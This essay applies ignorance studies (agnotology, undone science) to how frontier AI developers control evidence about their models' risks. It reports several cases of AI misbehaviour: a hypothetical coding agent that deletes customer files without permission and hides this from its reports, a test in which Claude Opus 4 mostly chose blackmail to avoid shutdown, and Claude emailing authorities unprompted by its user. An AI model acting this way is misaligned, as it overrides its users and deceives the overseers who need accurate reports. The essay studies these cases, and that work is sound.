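# Agnotology and Undone Science: How Ignorance About Frontier AI Systems Is Produced

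## What socially produced ignorance means and why it matters for frontier AI

Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions produce and maintain ignorance, whether by neglect, secrecy, selection or design. Proctor and Schiebinger (2008), in *Agnotology*, set out a programme for it because philosophers had a whole field about how we know things but hardly any theory of how and why we fail to know them. Undone science, a related idea from sociology, is research that social movements or civil society groups say is worth doing but that nobody funds, finishes or pays attention to. The standard cases concern cigarettes, industrial chemicals and military secrets. Proctor (2025), in *Ignorance Unmasked*, extends agnotology to deep fakes and to algorithms that amplify misinformation. Ignorance about the AI systems themselves is a separate subject, and it matters most for frontier models,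 the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a model that reads a customer's files, writes and runs programs, and reports back. An outsider cannot find out how often the agent does something the customer told it not to do and then leaves that out of its report. Individual customers know only about the cases they caught. A researcher can count cases in artificial tasks, but that doesn't show how often they occur in real use.

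The answer might be missing because nobody can produce it yet. For example, distinguishing an omission that hides something from a sloppy one may take methods that no one has invented. Or the method might exist, but nobody has used it to examine the records on the server. Someone inside the company might also have the figure and not have released it. Or an employee might have proposed the count, a manager guessed what it would turn up, and the count never happened.

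Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, but they need different remedies. More research money might produce the missing method, but it wouldn't get the unreleased figure published. A duty to publish would get that figure released, but it would also give the nervous manager another reason to avoid the count.

### Who holds the evidence about a frontier model

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models and control access to them. These companies are called developers. Training means running an enormous amount of text, code and other material through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves. Most customers reach the model over the internet and can only send inputs and read outputs. Some developers let anyone download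 the weights, so outsiders can inspect and alter the model, but they usually don't release the data it was trained on.

When a developer releases a new model, it normally publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the limits they revealed and the safeguards added. The developer chooses and runs most of these tests and writes the card itself. Results that a developer reports about its own model are called first-party evaluations, and results that anyone else reports are called third-party evaluations. Assessors are the outsiders who have to judge the model. They include specialist evaluation groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, regulators, scientific panels and independent researchers. Some can examine the model in much more depth than others.

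Unless the developer chooses to share them, outsiders don't have the weights, the training data, the logs of how people use the model, the internal tests (including any left out of the system card) or the unreleased models. The question about the coding agent depends on the usage logs, which are full of customers' private files. The developer therefore has a good reason to withhold them, but it could give the same reason if the logs were embarrassing.

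### Three kinds of ignorance

In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger, the historian of science Robert Proctor sorts ignorance into three kinds and concedes that the divisions are somewhat arbitrary.

Ignorance as a *native state* is what nobody has learned yet. Scientists value it as a starting point for the research they propose. The lack of a method for detecting concealment by an AI agent would be an example.

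Ignorance as *selective choice* arises because studying one thing means not studying another. Londa Schiebinger's example is colonial botany. European expeditions brought home quinine for malaria but left behind what African and Caribbean women knew about plants that end a pregnancy, such as the peacock flower. European governments wanted growing populations and had little use for such plants. Perhaps nobody ever decided to ignore this knowledge. Money can have the same effect. Proctor notes that the American military paid generously for carbon-14 research because it needed nuclear isotope work, while oxygen isotope analysis was underfunded. Unlike ignorance as a native state, this kind may not disappear with time alone, because skills die out, documents burn, and researchers who pursue one line of work do not always return to the questions they skipped.

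Ignorance as a *strategic construct* is ignorance that someone makes on purpose. The classic case is the tobacco industry, which Proctor (2008) describes in *Agnotology*. In 1954 American cigarette makers announced a Tobacco Industry Research Council in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. The council eventually paid for hundreds of millions of dollars of research, mostly basic biochemistry and very little of it related to smoking, which let the companies say they were studying the problem. Meanwhile they claimed to know of no hazard, insisted that scientists had no proof of one, and mailed doctors a newsletter blaming lung cancer on viruses, city life and bird keeping.

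The evidence of intent here is very strong because company staff wrote it down. One internal memo described the goal as creating "doubt about the health charge without actually denying it." Without such memos, the council would look like a generous funder of biochemistry with no particular focus. The evidence that the campaign worked is weaker. In a 1966 Harris poll, fewer than half of American adults called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, but a single poll cannot show how much of that ignorance the campaign caused. Proctor, who has testified against the industry in court, wants better measures of who does not know what.

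Not all ignorance is bad. Privacy rights limit what governments can know, and courts keep from juries some facts that would bias the verdict. Most archaeology journals refuse to publish artefacts without an acceptable provenance, because publication raises the artefacts' price and encourages looting. Protective withholding is another example. It means keeping information back because its release could help someone cause harm or would breach privacy or security.

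Secrecy can hold back science even when nobody is trying to mislead scientists. During the Second World War, researchers found long magnetic stripes on the seafloor that proved useful for detecting submarines, and the military kept their locations and even their existence secret until the 1950s. The stripes later became important evidence for continental drift, and Proctor thinks geologists could have accepted the theory years earlier had they seen them. Openness can also be misused. The tobacco industry helped to draft and pass the US Data Access Act of 1998, which let it obtain the raw data behind federally funded studies and look for flaws in findings it disliked.

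### Undone science and the chlorine dispute

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) argues that research tends to follow the assumptions and interests of people who are already powerful, because science is expensive and elites set the agenda for both public and private funders. The paper calls this only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree, and some research needs no grant.

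Their most useful case is a dispute over chlorinated chemicals, centred on the Great Lakes. Jeff Howard, one of the co-authors, interviewed twenty-seven people about it, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists. US and Canadian regulators took the chemicals one at a time and restricted each only once someone had shown it was harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body serving both countries, argued that regulators should presume the whole class dangerous, given the record of DDT and PCBs. Manufacturers would then have to show that any use they wanted to keep was both essential and safe.

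Regulators had neither the money nor the technical means to test all chlorinated chemicals one by one, because the class includes tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of industrial substances, by-products and breakdown products. Each finished study added a result about one chemical but brought regulators no closer to a systematic answer for the class. Howard calls this undoable science. A call for more safety research, if it means more one-by-one testing, helps sustain the arrangement that leaves the larger question unanswered. Nobody had systematically developed alternatives to chlorine chemistry either, after a century of investment in it.

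Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council replied that conclusions about a product have to rest on that product's own physical and chemical characteristics. This is a serious scientific objection that interviews cannot settle. But Howard's case does show that choosing the single chemical over the class as the unit of analysis decided which questions the system could ever answer. The campaigners stopped promoting their proposal in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty later phased out twelve pollutants, all of them chlorinated, each on the basis of its own record.

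The concept has limits. *Undone science and social movements* (2015) describes undone science as a "known unknown", meaning that somebody has noticed the gap and asked for the work. A gap that no one has spotted does not count, however dangerous it is. A large literature does not rule out a gap either. Bell (2021), in *Symposium*, points out that missing research on a technology's risks often sits beside a much larger body of industry-funded research supporting its safety. And campaigners do not always want more science. Joanna Kempner, another of the 2010 co-authors, drew on interviews with forty-one researchers, some of whom had dropped lines of work for fear of activists; one refused to work with primates. Frickel and colleagues say that four cases cannot show how far the pattern extends.

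People disagree about which gaps in knowledge matter, and the sociologist Matthias Gross has terms for this. *Non-knowledge* is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. *Negative knowledge* is knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth having. *Nescience* is not even knowing that there is something to know, and it makes surprises possible. Writers use such terms with different and sometimes opposite meanings, as Gross complains in *The unknown in process*.

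The terms are useful when two groups view the same gap differently. Frickel and colleagues observe that undone science is non-knowledge to the movement asking for it and may be negative knowledge to a research elite. In their example, a marginal group of patient advocates and some allied scientists want research on environmental causes of breast cancer, while most advocates and the dominant cancer research networks treat it as a low priority. Both sides understand the facts but disagree about what is worth finding out. A weakness in Gross's scheme is that negative knowledge covers both "too dangerous to know" and "not worth the trouble". These are very different reasons for leaving research undone, and an organisation can easily give the more respectable one in place of the other.

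### Uncomfortable knowledge and strategic ignorance

The missing knowledge discussed so far mostly did not exist, but institutions also have to deal with existing knowledge they would rather be without. The anthropologist Steve Rayner's paper *Uncomfortable knowledge* starts from the premise that nobody can act on the world in its full complexity, so every institution works with a simplified version that leaves a great deal out. Uncomfortable knowledge is the omitted part that contradicts this version. Rayner also used the term "unknown knowns" for things we know but pretend not to know. Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge* presents these as the missing fourth item in Donald Rumsfeld's list of knowns and unknowns.

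Rayner described four ways of keeping such knowledge out. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, lists them in order of increasing sophistication:

- *Denial* is refusing to acknowledge or engage with the information. The American Planning Association abandoned its publicity plans for a study, due to appear in its own journal, that found the cost estimates for transport projects systematically misleading.
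- *Dismissal* is granting that the information exists and rejecting it as faulty or irrelevant. A Louisiana official rejected comparisons between residents' air samples and the state's limits because the samples covered minutes and the limits are averages over hours or a year.
- *Diversion* is setting up an activity that draws attention elsewhere, as the tobacco companies did with their research council.
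- *Displacement* is managing a stand-in for the problem. Shell began extensive air monitoring in Norco, Louisiana, but measured long-term averages, which cannot reveal the effects of the short spikes that flaring causes.

Rayner's labels are easier to apply than to prove, because almost any rejection of evidence will look like dismissal to the person who presented it. Frickel and colleagues, who describe the two Louisiana cases, do not use his terms, and the official had a point, because a few minutes of bad air does not establish an eight-hour average. Flyvbjerg co-wrote the study that the planners' association dropped, so his account gives one side of the dispute, though it quotes messages from the time in which the association's staff worried that the press would portray planners as guilty. The staff member involved later said that the article had enough news value to do without the association's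 help.

Strategic ignorance is not knowing, or appearing not to know, because it serves the interests of the person or organisation concerned. *Strategic unknowns* (McGoey, 2014) treats ignorance as a resource that people can use to deflect or conceal knowledge. In an interview with New Humanist, McGoey explained that psychologists usually mean one person's avoidance of unwelcome facts, whereas sociologists include what institutions do to stop such facts from spreading. The interview's examples include Rupert Murdoch's defence that he knew nothing of phone hacking at his newspapers, and Tony Blair's pressure on the attorney general to halt a bribery investigation into the arms company BAE Systems. Halting an investigation goes further than pleading ignorance, because it prevents the evidence from being produced at all. McGoey admits that no one can say how common strategic ignorance is, because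 the most successful cases go undetected.

The legal distinction between wilful blindness and negligence helps with the manager who stopped the count. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes a firm as wilfully blind when it is aware that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to inquire is negligence. As a formal marker of wilful blindness, the paper proposes that the firm could run an easy procedure $\pi_c$, whose score for the fact $\varphi$ would be close to 1, and deliberately does not. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, whose definition Kornhauser discusses, define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. They are most interested in cases where the information would be easy to get. A developer would fit if it could settle the question about its coding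 agent with an afternoon's search of its logs, had reason to suspect the answer, and told staff to leave the logs alone, but not if the idea of searching had never come up. An outsider who sees only that no figure exists cannot tell which of these happened.

Many real cases probably fall between deliberate and accidental ignorance. *Beyond evidence versus truthiness* (Paul and Haddad, 2019) examines vaccination records in Austria, where regions either did not collect individual-level data or did not share it. Epidemiologists, doctors and women's groups asked for a harmonised registry. Officials answered that it would cost too much, although Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands run such systems. A registry would also have made it much easier to see how well the vaccination programme and its doctors were performing. Paul and Haddad found no intention to keep anyone uninformed, but they did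 not think the gap was an accident either. They call this "convenient uncertainty", a routine neglect that no one planned and that the people in charge have little reason to end.

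## Theory: how ignorance studies are applied to AI companies

Austrian officials said that a vaccination registry would cost too much. AI companies can explain missing information differently, by saying that nobody understands their models well enough to provide it. Sometimes that is true. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that companies also give this reason when they already have the facts or could find them out. She calls this practice *algorithmic agnotology*.

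### Nelson's argument

Nelson developed the idea mainly in lectures. The abstract for one lecture at the University of Washington, published in Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), lists the methods as technical obscurantism, selective transparency, and presenting AI's systemic limitations as mysterious. *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (Society + Technology at UW, 2025) reports that she compared AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries and urged her audience not to accept the unknown as inevitable.

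By April 2026 the argument had become more precise. The abstract in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026) distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, about what more research could reveal, from *stochastic* uncertainty, about what is inherently unknowable. Nelson claims that AI companies blur the two, which makes opacity they have chosen look like a technical fact. Her evidence is company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature.

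The coding agent shows why the distinction matters. A language model usually picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random. The same request can therefore produce different results, and nobody can say exactly what the agent will write for a given customer tomorrow. But an insurer doesn't need to know which house will burn down to know roughly how many will. Suppose the company draws 10,000 sessions at random from its logs and finds that the agent concealed a broken instruction in 100 of them. The estimated rate is 1 percent, with a standard error of

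$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate very probably lies between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. "The model is unpredictable" is a fair description of one session and a poor excuse for having no rate. (Recognising concealment is a separate difficulty, and there the company's ignorance may be real.)

Nelson's two terms don't obviously cover facts that the company already has. A developer could disclose which books it trained its model on without anyone doing more research. Elsewhere, in *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) does object to this kind of secrecy, complaining that companies keep training data undisclosed, update models without warning, and can revoke researchers' access or price it beyond their reach. She sees a strong case for social scientists to refuse proprietary models entirely.

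### A real mystery and a kept secret

Nelson's argument should work better for some missing facts than for others. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes a test Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails from an engineer who planned to shut it down. The emails also implied the engineer was having an affair. The set-up left the model two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and 84 percent of its responses described blackmail.

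Anthropic's researchers can inspect every weight in the model, but they still cannot fully explain the 84 percent figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. Salvaggio, a severe critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei on this.

Nelson's charge does not fit this case. Amodei was writing about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In Nelson's terms, he was treating the gap in knowledge as epistemic, something more research could close. Anthropic had also disclosed how it set up the test, which is why Salvaggio could object that the scenario steered the model towards blackmail.

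Philosophers already called this kind of ignorance *epistemic opacity*. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, credits the term to Paul Humphreys, who saw a parallel between neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. People can also test a process they can't follow step by step. Nelson, the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta asked five widely used chatbots questions about US elections and found, without needing to understand the models' internals, that the answers were routinely inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

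The developer chose the training data and can search it. Salvaggio distinguishes interpretability from what he calls transparency, which would mean publishing the training data, the criteria for judging that data, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. His example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Salvaggio traces much of its distinctive character to a line in the system prompt that told it to give "truthful and based insights". Publishing such a line requires no advance in neuroscience or mathematics, and Salvaggio calls keeping it hidden "just a policy decision".

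Nelson's argument is most convincing here. The quotations Salvaggio collects show executives talking about how little they understand, and the secrecy about training data is clear. The argument's weakness is that the quotations don't show an executive answering a question about training data by saying that the model is a black box. Readers may do most of the blurring themselves, when they hear that models are mysterious and stop asking about the parts that are understood.

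A developer also doesn't know everything about its training data just because it holds the data, since no one can read a whole training set. The company could quickly search for a particular book, but finding out which documents made the model inclined to blackmail is again a problem of interpretability. Salvaggio also describes models more broadly as systems that mimic text and mostly return whatever is most common in their data. That description was too simple in 2025 and is even less accurate now, but his point about disclosure doesn't depend on it.

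### Four ways to manage information about risk

Nelson's account mostly concerns how companies talk about the unknown. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, cover more of the process, from how companies decide what to study to whether they acknowledge what they find. They draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe four types of practice, and match them with seven categories of policy options. They argue that AI developers often control how evidence about risk is produced and shared, and may have incentives to "preclude, conceal, or distort" it. This argument is about opportunity and motive, and showing that a given company has done any of these things would take separate evidence.

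*Information generation* means influencing what research people do and how they do it. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that AI companies do a large fraction of AI safety research, so their priorities determine much of what anyone learns. They can also influence outside research. *The risks of industry influence in tech research* argues that technology companies control the data, funding and platform access that outsiders need to study their products. The usual safeguards, such as ethics review and conflict-of-interest statements, can put independent researchers at a disadvantage relative to researchers with industry ties.

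In an interview, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), Nelson raised a related worry that research risks being captured by the effort to fix what companies do. She had just published a paper with some thirty others on how outsiders could detect flaws in AI systems, so she wasn't dismissing that effort. But a researcher who spends three years finding faults in a chatbot has let the company choose her subject, even if she has had no contact with it.

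*Information visibility* concerns who gets to see the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers deliberately disclose most of the information they share about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. The exceptions come mainly from employees. In 2024, several current and former staff at frontier AI companies signed an open letter demanding a "right to warn". Ezell and Bucknall also include visibility inside the company. If the product team finds that the coding agent hides its mistakes and the safety team never hears of it, the company can sincerely tell a regulator that its safety team knows of no such problem.

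*Perceived information credibility* is about how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it. The traditional way to undermine it is to call the evidence too weak. Kayser-Bril (2026) reports in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that experts for Meta and YouTube did this in a lawsuit over addictive design.

In a less familiar version, evidence of a model's risk also serves as evidence of its quality. In another experiment that Salvaggio recounts, Anthropic gave Claude documents about a trial of a fictional drug, Zenavex, and told it to "act boldly in service of your values". Claude then wrote emails to the government and the news organisation ProPublica alleging fraud. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, speculated that Anthropic might have publicised the episode partly to make the model look impressive. Whatever the motive, a reader who knows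 that Claude was told to act boldly will judge the result differently from one who has heard only that an AI turned whistleblower.

*Information acknowledgment* means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. Securities filings are a good place to look for it, since American listed companies must disclose material risks and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. "Material" here means that the risk matters to investors. If the coding agent deletes a customer's files and the customer bears the whole loss, the company can leave the episode out of its filing without breaking any rule. Supporters of a broader standard, called impact materiality, want companies to disclose risks to the people affected even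 when those risks never cost the company anything.

The law can discourage acknowledgment more directly. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that, without legal protection, developers, evaluators and government bodies might have strong reasons to suppress information about a risk that nobody yet knows how to fix. The public also ends up knowing less when an employee follows a lawyer's advice to put nothing in writing, even if the employee has no wish to mislead anyone.

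### Proving intent

In *Field Theory*, Nelson calls opacity "a political and economic strategy" because commercial incentives and institutional arrangements make it profitable. But opacity can be profitable without being deliberate. A company may publish little because its staff are rushing to the next release, or because writing up old tests is nobody's job. If this silence is also profitable, the company has little reason to change. Paul and Haddad's "convenient uncertainty" describes this better than "strategy".

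Some gaps in outsiders' knowledge would remain even if developers were completely willing to share. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that part of what developers know is tacit and hard to convey, even under a rule that requires sharing. An engineer who has trained many models may sense that a test result is wrong without being able to write down why. An outsider who asks for the reasoning and gets a vague answer could easily mistake this for evasion.

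Nelson herself sometimes prefers an innocent explanation. In the podcast interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she attributes the sudden release of ChatGPT in 2022 to a market race, and the warnings of extinction that accompanied the new products to a lack of self-awareness among well-meaning scientists.

Ignorance about AI may also have structural causes rather than deliberate ones. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses how OpenAI and Anthropic describe the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that the two companies became the main source of the public picture of AGI because the capacity to build a technology brings the authority to define it. The paper expressly does not accuse them of claiming this position illegitimately, and it also blames governments' retreat from investing in and governing frontier technology.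 If this is right, trying to expose a secret plan would change little, because there need not be one, and public investment in the ability to build and study these models might change more.

The best way to prove intent is to compare what a company knew privately with what it said, or paid others to say, because either one alone would prove much less. At an event on research sponsorship reported by the National Academies, a speaker named Michaels made this comparison for fossil fuel companies. The companies had predicted the effects of greenhouse gases very accurately in internal papers, while funding groups that said nobody knew enough to act.

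Evidence from outside a company rarely shows why the company acted as it did. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project that searched news articles around major AI events and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which regulators and public bodies come to act in companies' interests. Such articles can establish that a company opposed a rule, but they are much worse at establishing its reasons, and a researcher looking for patterns of capture will probably mistake ordinary lobbying for capture.

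One reply is to stop asking what the company meant and ask what it could have known. *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, which also supplied the formal marker of wilful blindness, proposes an index for this:

$$\mathcal{K}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{\varphi} w(\varphi)\,\mathbf{1}\{S(\varphi) \ge \theta(\varphi)\}}{\sum_{\varphi} w(\varphi)}$$

Each $\varphi$ is a fact that matters, and $w(\varphi)$ is how much it matters. $S(\varphi)$ is a score for how well the company could establish the fact with its present staff and tools, and $\theta(\varphi)$ is the minimum score required. The bracketed condition equals 1 if the score meets that threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The index is therefore the weighted share of these facts that the company could establish.

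In an example with three facts about the coding agent, how often it deletes files without permission has weight 5, how often it conceals the deletions has weight 3, and which customers suffer most has weight 2. If the company could establish the deletion rate and the customers most affected but has no reliable way to detect concealment, its index is $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$. An outsider could then fairly ask why the company has not answered the questions about deletions and customers, without assuming anything about its motives.

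The paper adds that AI tools can improve the index by making investigation cheaper and more accurate. That makes "we could not have known" an awkward defence for a company that sells such tools. But somebody has to choose the weights and thresholds, and calculating $S$ requires knowledge of the company's internal systems that outsiders usually lack. The index also can't settle blame, because a company that could have found something out may have had no duty to look.

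### Every searchlight leaves something dark

In their conversation *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, the historians of science Galison and Proctor compare research to shining a light on one thing while "almost everything else remains in the dark", sometimes because somebody deliberately keeps it there. This comparison raises a serious objection to much of agnotology. If all research leaves most things unstudied, an unstudied question is not by itself a sign that anything went wrong. A critic needs a baseline, some idea of how much ignorance there would be without a company's influence.

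*Smokescreen* cites a 2022 study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2 percent of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology. On its own, this figure shows that AI researchers paid little attention to harm, but not that companies were the cause. Many technical papers in any field don't mention misuse, so attributing the omission to companies would require a comparison with, say, chemistry papers, or AI papers whose authors had no connection to industry.

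Several baselines are possible, and all are imperfect. One is the industry's own past, which AI Frontiers uses when it says that companies have become increasingly opaque about their safety results. But models also became more dangerous and competition more intense over the same years, and either could explain some of the increased opacity. Work by independent researchers with equal access would be a better baseline, but there are too few such researchers.

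The most useful baseline may be what a company measures for its own purposes. Suppose the developer of the coding agent has software that sorts the agent's logs by whether the customer seemed satisfied. Sorting the same logs by whether the agent deleted something without permission is probably no harder. If the company has done the first for two years and never tried the second, cost and privacy don't explain the difference very well. This comparison only works between tasks of similar difficulty, though. Counting subscriptions is far easier than judging whether a model meant to deceive someone, so a company that does only the counting may simply have chosen the easier task.

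Frickel and colleagues' definition of undone science partly avoids the problem because it counts only research that somebody outside has asked for. That gives a list of gaps to investigate, but it doesn't settle whether the people asking were right about what deserved funding.

### Turning the charge on the critics

Anyone who chooses what to study can face the same accusation, that the gaps they leave suit them. A foundation that pays for research on AI takeover has less money for research on discriminatory hiring software, and a campaigner who writes only about hiring software leaves out biological weapons. Philanthropic funders of safety research and academic critics of the industry both have beliefs and reputations to protect. Showing that a gap suits someone is therefore not enough to prove wrongdoing.

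Developers, funders and critics have unequal power over the evidence, even if all are held to the same standard. That standard would ask whether a funder rejected proposals because of what they might find, or whether a critic left out a result she knew about. A foundation that ignores a question usually leaves others free to study it if they can find the money, while a developer that closes its usage logs prevents anyone outside the company from studying them. In Ezell and Bucknall's terms, critics and funders can influence which research gets done and how credible it seems, but they have much less control over who sees evidence from inside a company. A foundation that paid for most of a small field would be a harder case, because researchers might avoid topics it disliked even if it never rejected a proposal.

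### Companies that advertise the danger

Agnotology was built to explain behaviour like that of tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous. The heads of several AI companies appear to do the opposite when they say publicly that their products could kill everyone.

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, replies that the warnings are a new strategy with an old purpose. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes. Two open letters followed, one in March calling for a moratorium on new language models and one in May about extinction. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the May letter and, moments later, praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Earlier policy documents,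 such as a 2016 US government document and a 2021 Commission one, had not listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. On this account, talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small and the companies look indispensable, a tactic Rayner would have called diversion.

The timing fits, but it would also fit if officials were responding to ChatGPT, which had appeared a few months before. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the March letter kept to the moratorium. That suggests insincerity, though a company that wants everyone to stop may still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril presents the motive as a guess, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in a secret meeting. The article's description of extreme risk as an idea borrowed from *The Terminator* is a separate and weak claim, since a warning can be useful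 to the person who gives it and still be correct.

A better reply to the objection, which requires no theory about the warnings, is that a company can be frank about one risk and secretive about another. Its chief executive may tell a parliament that AI could end civilisation while its lawyers withhold the number of customers whose files its coding agent deleted. The warning is too general to check against a log, whereas the number is specific and might lead to refunds. A company's public warnings are therefore very weak evidence for or against the claim that it is withholding particular results.

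### When withholding protects people

Some secrecy about AI is plainly right. If a tester finds that a model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen, publishing a full account of that step would help others carry it out. Publishing details of a software flaw before the owner has fixed it helps attackers exploit it. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it with the safeguards removed, so a developer shouldn't publish in detail how the weights are protected. Usage logs contain people's medical worries, business plans and passwords.

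Trade secrets are more contentious, because they mainly protect the company. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes intellectual property as a barrier that often puts crucial information out of reach. It also reports the legal scholar Mark Lemley's opposing argument that if the law protects a software secret, its owner can spend less on physical barriers such as encryption and may share more. For example, a developer might be more willing to show an inspector its training method if it could sue over a leak. Whether AI companies respond this way is an empirical question.

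These reasons justify keeping material from the public, but not all of them justify keeping it from everyone. A useful test for telling protective withholding from self-serving secrecy is whether a trusted assessor could see the material in confidence. If the only problem is that terrorists might read a biology report, showing it to a cleared government scientist in a locked room should be acceptable, and a company that refuses needs to give some other reason.

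Proposals for sharing information already work along these lines. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to governments and to one another, with independent experts receiving key parts and giving advice. One co-author was at Google DeepMind, so the idea comes partly from within the industry. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop also favoured tiers, with general insights for a wide audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure, meaning which events lead to which others, was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well to other settings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' own industry body, accepts the need for such channels but wants them "precisely scoped",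 which could mean either keeping dangerous detail out of them or keeping them small.

An assessor doesn't always have to take the material away, or even see all of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a simple way to check a developer's declarations. The developer loads its training code and a record of how it divided its computing power among projects onto a closely supervised computer, and an employee helps the inspector check the declarations against them. The same approach would suit the coding agent's logs. The assessor could run an agreed search on the company's own machines and take away only a count, so customers' privacy would no longer be much of a reason to refuse.

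The test can give the wrong answer. Every extra person with access adds some risk of a leak, so a developer might reasonably refuse to hand over a copy of its weights while allowing an inspection on site. It might also fear that anything it shows an assessor will be used in a lawsuit. That fear is self-interested, but it isn't a sign that the material is damning. A company can also pass too easily. If it picks and pays the assessor and forbids publication, the public learns nothing from the assessment. The people who will rely on the verdict must trust the assessor, who must be free to report a conclusion even when the evidence stays secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices, and such a scheme would have to settle these terms before assessments began.

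If nobody has made a count for an assessor to inspect, the company should have to say whether it would let the assessor make one.

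## Mathematical models: why a company may hide a result or never run the test

An assessor who finds no figure for how often a company's coding agent conceals its mistakes has to decide how much to infer from the omission. Economists have studied this kind of problem since about 1980, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods. Their models show which facts would make a company's silence suspicious, but they can't establish that any AI company has hidden anything.

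### When silence gives the company away

Suppose a seller knows how good a product is and may stay silent but can't lie, and everyone knows this. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller who announces "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Customers therefore assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller said, and the seller, expecting this, discloses everything.

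Economists call this *unravelling*. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grades run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will guess that a silent student has 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of the silent group to 2.45. This continues until only the very worst students stay silent. The process depends on a ban on lying and an employer who reasons this way, but it needs no disclosure law.

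Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and chooses which to show. It assumes that the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom admitted that this assumption is extreme.

Outsiders can rarely verify what a frontier developer discloses. They can sometimes repeat a published test on the released model, but they can't check a rate that the company calculated from private usage logs, and they usually can't tell whether a system card lists every test. The assumption that readers are careful holds only for some audiences. A bank choosing a coding agent may notice what the system card leaves out, but most individual users probably never open it.

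Publishing can also be costly, for example because it shows competitors how a company works. Smith sets out a model, which goes back to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, in which every disclosure costs $c$. A company then speaks only if its product's value $x$ is above a threshold $T$, where

$$T - c = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x \le T].$$

The right-hand side is the average value of the silent companies' products, which is also the price customers will pay for one. If values run evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, the threshold is 20 and customers pay 10 for a silent company's product. Silence still lowers what customers will pay, but they no longer assume the product has the lowest possible value. Many test results would cost a developer very little to publish, though dangerous details, such as how a model helps with pathogens, are an exception.

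### Untested or hidden

Unravelling also fails if outsiders don't know whether the company has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the model that Smith's lecture draws from this paper, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise finds that investors' uncertainty leads to only partial disclosure.

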